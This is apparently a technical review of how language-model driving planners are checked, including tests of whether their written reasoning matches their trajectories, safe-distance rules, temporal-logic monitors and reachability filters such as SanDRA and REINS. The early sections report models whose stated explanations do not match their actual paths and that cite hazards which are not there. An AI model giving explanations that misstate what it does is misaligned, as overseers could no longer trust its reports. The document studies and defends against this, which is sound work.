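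In contrast, AutoVLA's path moved more when its text was deleted (0.45 m on nuScenes and 0.67 m on NVIDIA's data) than when the decision in the text was changed (0.01 to 0.26 m). ORION also responded more to missing text than to altered text, and inverting the decision moved its path no further than paraphrasing the text did.

The same study compared each model's stated direction with its unedited path. When AutoVLA said it would go left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 nuScenes scenes and 66 of 74 events from NVIDIA's data. The path matched the stated direction in 71 of 155 cases for Alpamayo 1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, which is no better than chance.

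AutoVLA's good score does not mean that its reasoning steers the car. Its input includes a driving instruction, and the text and the path may both follow that instruction, which would explain why they agree so well even though rewriting the decision has little effect.

Alpamayo's poor score may also make the problem look worse than it is. Its sentences often describe a small sideways move, such as a nudge to the right around a stopped truck, but the researchers judged direction by the side on which the path ended. On a road that bends left, a car could nudge right and still finish to the left of where it started. This can't fully explain the score, though. In one scene, when the researchers erased the object that Alpamayo 1.5 had named, its stated nudge switched from right to left but the path stayed about the same.

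### Why the results for Alpamayo 1.5 disagree

| | Nguyen, Guo and colleagues | Chembu and Rao, replacement test | Manalu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | Simulated streets | One recorded scene | 349 recorded events |
| Traffic | None, or one obstacle | Open junction, green light | Varied, with other road users |
| Change to the text | Stop or accelerate | Stop, accelerate or turn | Speed, direction or both |
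| Type of test | Open-loop and closed-loop | Open-loop | Open-loop |
| Result | 20.1 m less travelled after 5.9 s | No visible effect | Path moves 0.48 to 0.64 m on average |

Most of the gap between 20 m and about half a metre comes from the type of test. In the closed-loop test, the false sentence was present at every step and its effects added up. In Uber's open-loop test, the same sentence about a stationary car shortened the planned path by 0.39 m at two seconds. If that difference grew as under steady braking, it would reach about 4 m by the end of Alpamayo's 6.4-second path. Manalu and colleagues found that the endpoint moved by about 2 m. The comparison is rough, since not all of their edits called for a stop, but it suggests that the two results are within roughly a factor of two. The effect is larger in the simulator, as expected if unfamiliar images give the text more weight.

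The difference between speed and steering explains another part of the disagreement. Uber's team tested only whether the car should stop or go and found that the text had a clear effect, while the coin-toss result concerns steering left or right. A model could respond to "stop" and still fail to carry out "nudge left", so an engineer should not infer one from the other.

Neither point accounts for Chembu and Rao's result. Their explanations included an order to brake for a red light, and their scene, a green light with a clear way ahead, closely resembles Uber's empty street. Real images are not the reason either, because the October study found an effect on them. The remaining candidates are the use of a single scene, in which the vehicle was already accelerating, and perhaps the way the researchers inserted the text.

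NVIDIA designed the action expert to read the text, so it is particularly odd that the path did not change when the text was the only scene-specific information left. The replacement text may not have reached the action expert in a usable form. Chembu and Rao present the test as an existence proof and limit their conclusion to that scene. The other two studies deserve more weight because they used more scenes and stronger controls. Their results indicate that Alpamayo 1.5's text does influence speed, but only to a limited extent.

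For ORION there is no such conflict. All three studies found that its path hardly depends on the meaning of the words it reads.

### Whether models look at the road, and whether they know when they can't see

A model that ignores its own text may still drive well if it uses the images, and Manalu and colleagues found some evidence that models do use them. In 425 cases across AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models, they erased from the video the object that the model had named as its reason for acting. When the models ran again, none of the new explanations relied on the missing object.

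Small general-purpose models did worse in a November 2026 study. Gangisetty and colleagues took photographs of roads in clear weather, generated versions with fog, rain or snow, and asked the models questions about what the driver should do. The least sensitive model, Moondream 2B, changed its answer between the clear and altered images in 13% of pairs, and the most sensitive, PaliGemma 3B, in 39%. Fog doesn't change the correct answer to every question, so a model shouldn't change its answer every time, but one that almost never does is unlikely to be using the weather at all.

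Five of the six models also scored close to chance or below it on negated questions about the weather scenes, such as whether headlights are not required. Only Qwen2.5-VL 7B did clearly better, at 73%. When the models gave reasons for their wrong answers, they often cited hazards that were not in the picture, such as a wet road. Driving systems built on such models may inherit this weakness, but none of the six is a driving model, so the results do not give a failure rate for vehicles.

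A planner should also detect when the images lack the information needed to answer a question. In the paired test by Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, also from November 2026, five models without special training still answered in 30 to 71% of cases where necessary evidence was missing. The best, Gemma-4-12B, both answered correctly with the evidence and abstained without it on 44% of the questions. The worst, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, did both on 9%.

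Results were especially poor on questions about motion. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 83% of the time when it had enough images to tell how a vehicle was moving, but it almost always gave an answer even when the evidence of motion was missing, so it passed both halves of the test on only 1% of the questions. The false statement in the car-following case is the same kind of error, since a single image of a car 30 m ahead does not show whether it is pulling away.

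Fine-tuning on paired examples, with abstention as the correct response when evidence was missing, cut Gemma's rate of unsupported answers from 30% to 0.4% and Qwen's from 51% to 1.7%. Both models also answered more questions correctly when the evidence was present, so they were not simply refusing everything. The test scenes were new to the models but came from the same dataset as the training scenes, and the researchers had removed the evidence in the same way. It is unclear whether the improvement would hold when a dirty lens or a van blocks the view, or for a model that has to output a path.

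### Checking the text or the path

Checking the model's reasoning would catch some hallucinated decisions in some models, but it can't replace a check on the trajectory. In the car-following case, a program could compare the sentence "the car ahead is pulling away" with a radar measurement and reject the accompanying command if the two didn't match.

A text checker would mostly raise false alarms with ORION. If it rejected every output with an invented object, it would reject at least half of ORION's outputs whenever a pedestrian was in the lane, and the rejected paths would not necessarily be the dangerous ones. It would also miss danger. In the Uber experiments, ORION sped up after receiving a text instruction to stop, and a checker that read only the text would have classified the response as cautious.

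Detecting hallucinations would help more with Alpamayo 1.5, because a false sentence can change the vehicle's speed. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues propose detecting them before they reach the network that generates the path. If removing the sentence barely changes the path, as the deletion test suggests, a system could simply delete a suspect sentence and let the model plan from the images alone. Nobody has yet shown that this is safe, and it would not help when the sentence is correct but the path goes in the wrong direction.

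Weakening the link between the language model's text and the vehicle's actions doesn't remove the need for a safety filter either. Chen and colleagues used the language model only to advise a separate driving network, which could learn to discount bad advice. Their system crashed less often than the alternatives they tested, but it still crashed in 39% of runs in dense simulated traffic with a hidden pedestrian.

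A trajectory check works the same way for all of these models because it does not use the text. In the trials where Alpamayo 1.5 hit the pedestrian by the kerb, such a check could have stopped the car if its own sensors had detected the pedestrian.

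## How do written rules and formal traffic law filter a model's plan?

A rule-based filter compares each proposed plan with requirements that engineers wrote in advance, such as a minimum following distance or a ban on crossing a solid line. Traffic law is often too vague for a program to check, so a large part of the work is turning phrases such as "a safe distance" into numbers and formulas.

### The safe-distance rule

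German traffic law generally requires drivers to stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop safely even if it brakes suddenly. To put a number on this, suppose the car ahead brakes as hard as it can and the ego vehicle brakes a moment later. A car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v travels v²/(2b) before it stops. The ego vehicle also travels v·t during its reaction time t. It avoids a collision if it needs no more room than the gap plus the stopping distance of the car ahead, so the smallest safe gap is

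d = v²/(2b) − v_lead²/(2b_lead) + v·t

Lin and colleagues use a reaction time of 0.4 s, braking of 6 m/s² for the ego vehicle and braking of 12 m/s² for the car ahead. The last value is cautious, since ordinary tyres cannot brake that hard. In the car-following case, with both cars at 20 m/s,

d = 400/12 − 400/24 + 20 × 0.4 = 33.3 − 16.7 + 8 = 24.7 m

The gap is 30 m, so an order to keep the current speed passes. The order to accelerate at 2 m/s² looks acceptable at first, but it fails when the filter checks the next two seconds of the plan. The table assumes that the car ahead holds its speed.

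| Time | Ego speed | Gap | Gap required | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 m/s | 30.0 m | 24.7 m | Kept |
| 0.5 s | 21 m/s | 29.8 m | 28.5 m | Kept |
| 1 s | 22 m/s | 29.0 m | 32.5 m | Broken |
| 2 s | 24 m/s | 26.0 m | 40.9 m | Broken |

The plan breaks the rule after about 0.6 seconds, almost five seconds before the cars would collide. The required gap grows much faster than the actual gap shrinks, because stopping distance rises with the square of speed.

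Two-thirds of the 24.7 m comes from the assumption that the car ahead can brake twice as hard as the ego vehicle. If both cars braked at 6 m/s², the 8 m of reaction distance would be enough. The distance the filter requires therefore depends heavily on the braking ability of the car ahead, which the ego vehicle has little information about.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a fuller set of rules built around a safe distance. The three researchers worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. Industry standards have since drawn on rules of this kind.

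The RSS distance allows for the possibility that the ego vehicle is still accelerating, at up to a, during its reaction time:

d = v·t + ½·a·t² + (v + a·t)²/(2b) − v_lead²/(2b_lead)

With the values above and a = 2 m/s², the car-following case requires a gap of 27.5 m. With a = 6 m/s², it requires 33.6 m, so the 30 m gap is too short.

RSS also prescribes a "proper response" for when the gap becomes too short. During the reaction time, the ego vehicle may do anything except accelerate at more than a. It must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Once stopped, it must not move off while the gap is too short.

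If the planner commands an acceleration of 2 m/s² in the car-following case, the gap becomes too short after 0.3 seconds, and the ego vehicle must start braking by 0.7 seconds. If the car ahead brakes at 12 m/s² from 0.3 seconds onwards, the ego vehicle stops right behind it. The formula includes no safety margin, so an engineer would want to add one.

The proof that this works is by induction. The ego vehicle starts in a safe situation. Each time the gap becomes too short, the proper response still has just enough room to prevent a collision, and it continues until the gap is safe or the ego vehicle has stopped. The ego vehicle therefore never hits the car ahead, provided that the car ahead never reverses and never brakes harder than b_lead. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a computer-checked proof for motion along the lane, made with the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

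The RSS rules require a vehicle not to hit the car ahead, not to cut in recklessly, not to insist on its right of way, to take care where its view is limited, and to avoid any accident it can avoid without causing another. The vehicle calculates a separate acceleration limit for each nearby car and obeys the strictest. This keeps the calculation short, but it works only because no RSS rule requires a car to speed up when another approaches from behind. Such a rule could conflict with the need to brake for the car ahead.

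RSS aims to keep a vehicle from ever causing an accident, but it cannot guarantee that the vehicle will never be in one. A car with traffic on all sides cannot stop another driver from hitting it, and the only sure way to avoid that position is to stay parked. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore ask that the car allow for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. If everyone followed the rules, there would be no accidents, but in ordinary traffic a passenger in a car that follows RSS perfectly can still get hurt.

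Their case for rules over road testing applies well to language models. They calculate that road testing alone would take about 30 billion miles to show a rate of one fatality per billion hours of driving, and would have to start again after any change to the planning software. Developers replace language models often, but a rule check outside the model stays valid when the model changes.

Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, who formalised German rules for intersections, object that the RSS rules have no legal basis. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues present RSS as an interpretation of the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm others, and want regulators to set its numbers. The disagreement makes little practical difference for following distance, because the German requirement doesn't specify a reaction time or braking rates either.

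### From a traffic law to a formula

A following distance is one inequality, but many traffic rules concern the order and timing of events. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, can express them. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, translated German motorway rules in four steps, which look like this for the safe distance:

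1. Collect the legal sources. These include the German Road Traffic Regulation, an international convention on road traffic, court decisions and advice from lawyers.
2. Rewrite the rule in complete, plain language. The rewritten version adds a case that the requirement to stop safely leaves open: if another car cuts in, the ego vehicle has a fixed time t_c to restore the distance. Lawyers can check this version because it contains no mathematics.
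3. Define predicates, which are statements that are true or false at each moment. "In front", for example, means that the other car's rear bumper is further along the road than the ego vehicle's front bumper. "Keeps safe distance" means that the gap is larger than d.
4. Combine the predicates into a formula.

The result, with shortened names, is

G( same_lane ∧ in_front ∧ ¬O[0,t_c](cut_in ∧ P(¬cut_in)) ⇒ keeps_safe_distance )

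G means "at every moment", O[0,t_c] means "at some moment in the last t_c seconds", and P means "at the previous moment". The expression cut_in ∧ P(¬cut_in) is true only at the moment a cut-in begins. The formula therefore requires the ego vehicle to keep a safe distance at every moment from any car ahead in the same lane, unless that car started cutting in during the last t_c seconds.

A program called a monitor checks a plan against the formula. It takes the planned trajectory and a prediction of the other cars' movements, evaluates each predicate at each time step, and then evaluates the whole formula. In the example of the order to accelerate, the car ahead stays in the same lane and nobody has cut in, so the distance must be safe at every step. The distance is unsafe after one second. Because the rule begins with "at every moment", this single failure breaks it, and the monitor rejects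 the plan.

Some monitors also measure how far a plan is from breaking a rule. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) lists this as an advantage of temporal logic. In the car-following case, the margin is the actual gap minus the required gap, and it falls from 5.3 m at the start to −14.9 m after two seconds. The monitor scores the plan by its worst margin. A filter can use this score to choose between two plans that both pass, or to find the least bad plan when none passes.

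The cut-in exception makes the rule practical but weakens its protection. Suppose a van moves in 12 m ahead of the ego vehicle, with both travelling at 20 m/s. Without the exception, the ego vehicle would immediately break the rule through no fault of its own, and the filter would start the fail-safe manoeuvre. The exception lets the ego vehicle brake gently at 2 m/s² instead, restoring the safe distance after about 1.5 seconds. If the van braked hard at the start of those 1.5 seconds, the ego vehicle would hit the van even though it had obeyed the rule throughout.

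Maierhofer and colleagues tested their rules on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. Lin and colleagues left such rules out of their open-loop test because many human drivers break them. A planner trained on human driving will therefore propose some ordinary manoeuvres that a strict filter rejects.

### When rules conflict

German law also forbids abrupt braking without a good reason, which can conflict with the requirement to keep a safe distance. Lin and colleagues simulated a car approaching traffic lights at 7.7 m/s and told GPT-4o to "drive faster". It proposed three manoeuvres. The filter rejected the first two because they led to collisions. The third, slowing down in the same lane, avoided a collision but broke the rules because the car was going too fast to reach a safe distance without braking abruptly. With no lawful option left, the filter used the fail-safe manoeuvre, which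 brought the car to a standstill.

Lin and colleagues count a fail-safe manoeuvre as a good reason to brake hard, so the filter could do so under their rule. Maierhofer and colleagues instead allow hard braking whenever the distance to the car ahead is already too short. Both are reasonable readings of the law, but they can disagree on whether a plan is legal.

A second conflict involves the fail-safe manoeuvre. The motorway rule on stopping, as Maierhofer and colleagues formalised it, forbids a vehicle to stop on the carriageway or the shoulder unless it is in congestion or behind a stationary vehicle. The rule has no exception for emergencies, so a filter that applied it strictly would reject stopping on the shoulder even when that may be the safest option.

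Engineers usually resolve such conflicts by ranking the rules. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications* describes planners that relax the lower-ranked rules when no plan can satisfy every rule. In a safety filter, avoiding a collision has to rank above the ban on stopping. Other choices are harder, such as whether a car may cross a solid line to give a cyclist more room. Logic cannot settle these, so someone has to decide the ranking before the vehicle drives.

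In *No More Traffic Tickets*, Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues argue that an automated vehicle can fully control its compliance with traffic rules unless other road users break them. That seems right if the rules are well ranked, but other road users break traffic rules every day.

### Checking a language model's decisions

The easiest way to apply traffic rules to a language model is to put them in its prompt. Lin and colleagues tried this with three German rules, and GPT-4o's first suggestion was safe only slightly more often than without them. They therefore also check each suggestion against the rules' formulas, using reachability analysis to determine whether any safe and lawful trajectory carries it out.

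Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Empowering Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models*, built an early version of such a check, called a verifier shield. GPT-4 chose a lane on a simulated three-lane highway. Conventional software then looked for a trajectory in that lane that kept clear of every other car, treating each car's future position as a range instead of a single point. If no such trajectory existed, the system sent GPT-4 a message that its choice was unsafe and prompted it for another. If the second choice also failed, the car stayed in its lane and braked.

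The shielded car had no collisions in five episodes of 300 control steps each in highway-env. An earlier language-model driver with simpler safety rules crashed in four of its five episodes, and a failed call to the model spoiled the fifth. The shielded car was also slightly faster, averaging 34.3 m/s against 31.9 m/s. Five episodes are far too few to establish safety, because a system that crashed in 45% of episodes would still get through five without a crash about one time in twenty.

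The shield's fail-safe braking was also weaker than the safe-distance rule. Its formula gives no braking when both cars have the same speed, even if the gap is much too short for that speed. The formula also leaves out the car behind, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

*SafePilot* (Xu, Liu and Kong, 2026) describes a more recent design, developed for robots and vehicles in general, that gives the model specific feedback on what was wrong with its plan. In one example, a driver has to visit cities C and D before city G. GPT-4o first proposed a route that reached G without passing through D. The checker returned the route along with the rule it had broken, and GPT-4o's second route took a detour through D and passed.

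Xu and colleagues tested the method on 50 route problems with 7 to 15 cities and on 50 problems in which a robot arm had to rearrange 5 to 13 blocks. The model had up to 20 attempts at each problem. It solved more problems when the checker explained the error than when it only reported that the plan was invalid, and it solved very few in a single attempt. Its success rate still fell as the number of blocks grew. The method guarantees that any plan it outputs obeys the rules, but it may fail to output one.

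A correction loop like this suits decisions that can wait, such as choosing a route. GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds per answer in Lin and colleagues' tests. At that rate, 20 attempts would take almost two minutes, during which a car at 20 m/s would travel 2.2 km. A faster model would shorten the wait, but the vehicle would still need a safe action to carry out in the meantime.

### REINS: storing rules that have passed a check

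One way to avoid the wait is to save and reuse decisions that have passed a check, as *REINS* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does. In an unfamiliar scene, a language model proposes a rule made up of conditions and one of five actions, such as "slower" or "lane left". If the model suggests keeping a safe distance, for example, REINS expresses this through measurable quantities such as headway (the gap divided by the ego vehicle's speed) and time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed).

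The language model doesn't set most of the thresholds. REINS calculates them from driving data, for instance as a value that only a certain share of recorded situations exceeds. A learned model of traffic then predicts what will happen over the next few steps if the vehicle takes the proposed action. REINS accepts the rule only if every condition holds at every predicted step:

accept = p(ŝ) is true for every condition p and every predicted state ŝ

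The system stores accepted rules and looks them up when a similar scene occurs, which takes milliseconds. If it rejects a proposal and has no stored rule to use instead, it alerts a human and takes the action with the longest predicted time to collision.

Cui and colleagues compared REINS with eight other planners in four highway-env scenarios and on two sets of recorded German traffic. Each simulated episode lasted 100 steps, with 15 other vehicles in deliberately difficult traffic. The table compares REINS with Plan-R1, which had the fewest collisions of the eight.

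| Traffic | Steps in which REINS obeyed all its active rules | Episodes with a collision, REINS | Episodes with a collision, Plan-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 99.6% | 5.7% | 12.8% |
| Merging | 99.2% | 6.9% | 14.8% |
| Roundabout | 99.3% | 9.0% | 18.6% |
| Intersection | 98.4% | 9.1% | 20.4% |
| Recorded highway | 98.7% | 6.1% | 12.8% |
| Recorded roundabouts | 98.6% | 9.5% | 18.5% |

REINS halved the collision rate, but it still crashed in at least one episode in 18. Its 99.6% compliance rate still means one violation in every two or three 100-step episodes. The rules also depend on thresholds from data and a learned prediction, so no theorem links following them to avoiding a crash, as one does for RSS. Cui and colleagues say the collision rates are too high for deployment. They also gave the planners accurate information about the surrounding traffic, although in a separate test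 with noisy data and dropped frames, the highway collision rate rose only to 8.1%.

The check stopped many bad proposals. In a 1,000-episode highway run, 2.1% of roughly 39,000 proposals had an invalid format, and the prediction step rejected another 18.0%. Storing rules also made REINS less reliant on the language model, which it consulted in 70% of scenes during the first 250 episodes and 13% during the last 250. A version that could not add rules crashed in 9.6% of episodes.

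### Keeping the language model offline

Another option is to use the language model only during development. *Multi-Agent Orchestration with the Common-Sense Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs for Autonomous Driving* (Azarafza, Ehteshami Bejnordi and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which Claude wrote more than a thousand driving rules in advance, and the researchers kept about 100 that their CARLA simulation could carry out. During driving, a fixed program called the Safety Agent applies these rules. If it recommends a stop with enough confidence, the vehicle stops, whatever the other components recommend. A second program, which monitors conditions such as weather and traffic density, can force a stop in the same way.

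This removes the delay and prevents a hallucination during the drive, but a deterministic rule can still be a poor one. The Safety Agent classifies danger partly by time to collision, with "caution" below 5 seconds, "warning" below 3 and "emergency" below 1.5. In the car-following case, the time to collision two seconds into the acceleration is 26/4 = 6.5 seconds, which counts as low risk. It reaches the "emergency" level only 4.2 seconds into the acceleration, when the gap is 12.5 m and the safe-distance rule requires more than 60 m. Time to collision assumes that both cars hold their speed, so it doesn't account for the danger to the ego vehicle if the car ahead brakes. The Safety Agent might react sooner because it also has rules about following too closely.

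The published rules also seem to contain a slip. If an obstacle is closer than the emergency braking distance, the collision risk rises to at least 0.9, but a safe stop requires a risk above 0.9. An obstacle that raised the risk to exactly 0.9 would not trigger the stop through these two rules.

A test of the veto might have exposed this, but Azarafza and colleagues report none. They compare four versions of a learned controller for steering through bends. The best version stayed closest to the centre of the lane, but this is not evidence that the veto prevents crashes.

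### When a language model writes the rules

A filter with a wrong rule can reliably enforce the wrong behavior. It is therefore risky to let a language model write the rules or translate them from legal text. The risk is greater if the same model also drives, because it may misunderstand a rule the same way both times.

In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4.1 to translate 20 rules about solid white lines, taken from German court decisions, into Prolog, a logic-based programming language. With ordinary English and 19 worked examples, it got 12 right. With a simplified, more regular English, it got 11. It did best, with 15, when the prompt made it identify who must do what and describe the road scene before writing any logic. GPT-4.1 is now an old model and current ones would probably do better, but every rule in a filter must be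 right.

The mistakes were often small. In one rule, the model changed a lane for traffic going straight or turning left into a lane for traffic doing both. It also wrote conditions such as "safe distance" without a number, which no monitor can evaluate. It tended to turn an instruction to stop until the light turns green into a permanent ban, partly because Prolog has no built-in way to express time.

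Translating rules into temporal logic can introduce its own errors. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), which used requirements from aerospace systems, gives an example in which a model treated "unless" as a simple "not" and lost the meaning "until something happens". *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) sorted failed translations by type of error. In 32 cases the formula left out part of the requirement, and in 18 it lacked a temporal operator. In 23 the formula could be true even though the system had violated the requirement.

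That last kind of error is the most dangerous in a safety filter. If a model dropped the G from the safe-distance formula, the monitor would check only the first moment of each plan. In the car-following case, the gap at that moment is 30 m and the rule requires 24.7 m, so the order to accelerate would pass, and engineers might not notice the mistake until a crash. If the model instead replaced "if a car is ahead, keep a safe distance" with "a car is ahead and the distance is safe", the filter would reject every plan on an empty road, which engineers would notice on the first test drive.

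People can review the rules before anyone relies on them. In SafePilot, an expert checks each formula the model writes and sends it back until it is right. This takes little effort because the same formula serves every later plan for the same task. Engineers can also test a formula on cases with a known answer, such as the order to accelerate, which must fail, and the order to keep the current speed, which must pass. A theorem prover can confirm that a rule prevents collisions under the rule's assumptions, but not that the rule matches the law.

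Human review is practical for a fixed set of rules but harder for a system such as REINS, which adds rules as it drives after only an automatic check. Cui and colleagues audited the 57 rules it had added in the highway run and judged 54 consistent with driving guidelines and the other three too specific. They did this after the vehicle had started using the rules, but a real car would need the audit beforehand. New rules could wait for a person's approval between drives, though the system would then learn more slowly.

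## How does reachability analysis check a chosen manoeuvre?

Reachability analysis calculates where the ego vehicle and the other road users could be at each moment over the next few seconds and checks for overlaps. A rule monitor checks one planned trajectory against one prediction of the traffic, but reachability analysis works with sets of trajectories, so it can cover situations that no test drive has produced.

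Reachability analysis also checks further ahead than most safeguards on language models. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) points out that those safeguards usually assess risk one generation step at a time and may detect an unsafe outcome only after the system has committed to it.

### Two meanings of "reachable set"

Engineers use the term "reachable set" for two different things, which are easier to follow with separate names: outcome set and option set.

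An outcome set contains every state the vehicle might end up in if it follows a given plan. The commands u are fixed, while the starting state x₀ and the disturbances w can vary within stated bounds X₀ and W:

outcome set at step k = {x_k : x_{j+1} = f(x_j, u_j) + w_j for some x₀ in X₀ and some w_j in W}

If the set of the manoeuvre's possible outcomes never touches an obstacle, no disturbance the analysis allows for can cause a collision. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) applied this test to an automated car in drives at Carnegie Mellon University.

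An option set contains every state the vehicle could reach while staying safe. Here the commands are free, and a temporal-logic formula φ describes the manoeuvre:

option set at step k = {x_k : some sequence of commands leads to x_k, avoids all forbidden states on the way and satisfies φ}

If the option set is empty at any step, the vehicle has no safe way to carry out the manoeuvre.

In the car-following case, suppose the planner commands an acceleration of 2 m/s² and the vehicle delivers between 1.5 and 2.5 m/s². After two seconds, the ego vehicle is between 43 and 45 m from its starting point. If the car ahead has braked at 12 m/s² from the beginning, its rear bumper is at 46.7 m. The outcome set lies just short of that, so no collision is possible in those two seconds.

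Suppose the planner outputs only "accelerate", which could mean anything from 0.2 to 6 m/s². After two seconds, the ego vehicle could have covered between 40.4 and 52 m. The filter removes everything beyond 46.7 m, leaving an option set from 40.4 to 46.7 m. The vehicle can still accelerate gently for two seconds, but accelerating at 6 m/s² would end in a crash.

### Why the direction of the error matters

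Computers can rarely calculate these sets exactly. They calculate a larger, simpler set that is certain to contain the exact one, which engineers call an over-approximation. The effect of the extra states depends on the type of set:

| | Enlarged outcome set | Enlarged option set |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusive result | It misses every obstacle, so the plan is safe. | It is empty, so the manoeuvre is impossible. |
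| Inconclusive result | It touches an obstacle, but the plan may still be safe. | It is not empty, but a safe trajectory may not exist. |

If a program enlarges the outcome set above from 43–45 m to 42–46 m, the set still does not overlap the car ahead, and the proof holds. If it enlarges the set to 41–47 m, the filter rejects a plan that was collision-free over those two seconds, which makes the vehicle more cautious but not less safe.

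With an option set, the same kind of error can make the filter approve an impossible manoeuvre. Lin and colleagues represent the ego vehicle as a point that can accelerate sideways at up to 4 m/s². From a standstill, this point could move 3.5 m into the next lane in 1.3 seconds. A real car cannot move sideways without also moving forwards, so the option set can contain positions that the car cannot reach.

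*Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (2025) notes that approximate methods often overestimate risk and can leave the vehicle with no permitted action, while more accurate methods are too slow for complex traffic. In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff propose a compromise in which the computer first produces a coarse, cautious answer and then refines it for as long as time allows.

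### Predicting everything another driver may do

Planners usually predict the most likely behaviour of other road users. In the car-following case, a planner would predict that the car ahead will hold 20 m/s. Some planners attach probabilities to several behaviours. Althoff and Magdici object in *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks* that a probability of collision cannot prove that a manoeuvre is collision-free.

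Set-based prediction covers every behaviour allowed to another road user. CommonRoad's *SPOT*, a program that does this, includes full braking, full acceleration and any lane change, within physical limits and assuming that everyone obeys the traffic rules. When a road user breaks a rule, SPOT drops that assumption for them, which enlarges the area they might occupy. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) also includes road users who may be hidden from view.

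These areas grow quickly. If the car ahead can brake or accelerate at up to 12 m/s², its rear bumper could be anywhere along a 12 m stretch after one second and a 47 m stretch after two. A car behind it only has to stay clear of the near end, but a car that wants to merge or cross may have to avoid the whole stretch. Pek and Althoff warn in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* that a filter may therefore reject so many plans that the vehicle is left without a safe trajectory.

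### How SanDRA checks a language model's decision

Lin and colleagues built SanDRA to check a language model's decisions with option sets. It works in five steps:

1. A program describes the scene in text, including the lanes, the weather and the position and speed of each nearby vehicle. It also lists the available actions. There are four for speed (keep, accelerate, decelerate, stop) and three for lanes (follow, left, right).
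2. The language model returns three pairs of actions, ranked from best to worst.
3. SanDRA translates each pair into temporal logic. "Accelerate, follow lane" becomes G(a > 0.2) ∧ G(in current lane), so the acceleration must exceed 0.2 m/s² and the vehicle must stay in its lane at every moment. A change to the left becomes FG(in left lane), where F means "at some moment". The vehicle must reach the left lane and stay there until the end of the period checked.
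4. SanDRA calculates the option set for each time step and prunes it. It deletes states that overlap with the set-based prediction of other vehicles. If the check includes traffic rules, it also deletes states that would break them, using the likeliest prediction.
5. The first pair whose option set is non-empty at every step passes. If none passes, the vehicle carries out the fail-safe manoeuvre.

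The check uses the environment data, not the language model's reasoning, so a false sentence about the car ahead can affect the outcome only by changing the ranking of the actions.

SanDRA returns only a pass or fail for each pair. *Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2026) describes a more informative check for teams of people and robots. A language model translates an operator's instruction into a temporal logic formula. The check then splits the formula into parts and tests each separately, so it can identify which part of the mission is infeasible.

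In the earlier example of a car approaching traffic lights, GPT-4o first chose "accelerate, change right". SanDRA checked the next 2.5 seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds. Pruning left a very small option set after 2.3 seconds and an empty one after 2.4, because the predicted position of the vehicle ahead covered everything that was left. A check that stopped at 2.3 seconds would have approved the manoeuvre.

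GPT-4o's second choice, "keep speed, change right", also produced an empty set. Its third, "decelerate, follow lane", produced a non-empty set even with set-based prediction, but the set became empty when Lin and colleagues added the traffic rules.

### Results in simulated traffic

Lin and colleagues compared SanDRA with DiLu, an earlier language-model driver that reasons about the scene and reviews its own decisions. They used the highway-env simulator, with GPT-4o as the language model. The three settings were four lanes, four lanes with denser traffic, and five lanes with the same denser traffic. In each setting, they ran 10 random starting situations three times.

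The table gives the results for the three settings in order. Distances are averages over the runs without a collision.

| Version | Runs without a collision | Steps using the fail-safe manoeuvre | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 93.3 / 53.3 / 76.7% | None available | 117 / 95 / 102 m |
| SanDRA, likeliest prediction, no traffic rules | 83.3 / 73.3 / 83.3% | 6.5 / 6.8 / 7.3% | 114 / 94 / 99 m |
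| SanDRA, likeliest prediction, traffic rules | 100 / 96.7 / 100% | 25.2 / 25.0 / 26.1% | 84 / 68 / 73 m |
| SanDRA, set-based prediction, no traffic rules | 100 / 100 / 100% | 3.8 / 7.4 / 7.9% | 114 / 89 / 86 m |
| SanDRA, set-based prediction, traffic rules | 100 / 100 / 100% | 25.9 / 26.9 / 25.8% | 86 / 70 / 72 m |

The choice of prediction made a large difference. When SanDRA predicted that other cars would hold their speed and did not check traffic rules, it crashed in 18 of 90 runs. In the first setting, it crashed in five of 30 runs, compared with two for DiLu. The fail-safe manoeuvre could not always prevent a crash because the car sometimes had no safe action left by the time the filter used it.

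Adding traffic rules to the most likely prediction prevented all but one of the crashes. This is probably because the safe-distance rule assumes the car ahead can brake at 12 m/s², which makes up for some of what the prediction leaves out.

With set-based prediction, there were already no collisions, so adding the traffic rules could not reduce them further. The rules improved compliance with the law, but they raised the fail-safe rate to about 26% of steps and reduced the distance travelled by 16 to 25%. These drawbacks are partly due to the simulator, which usually starts the ego vehicle closer to the car ahead than the rule allows, so the ego vehicle has to brake hard in the first few steps. In one dense scene, DiLu hit the car ahead at step 8. From the same start, SanDRA first used several fail-safe actions to make room and then followed GPT-4o's plan.

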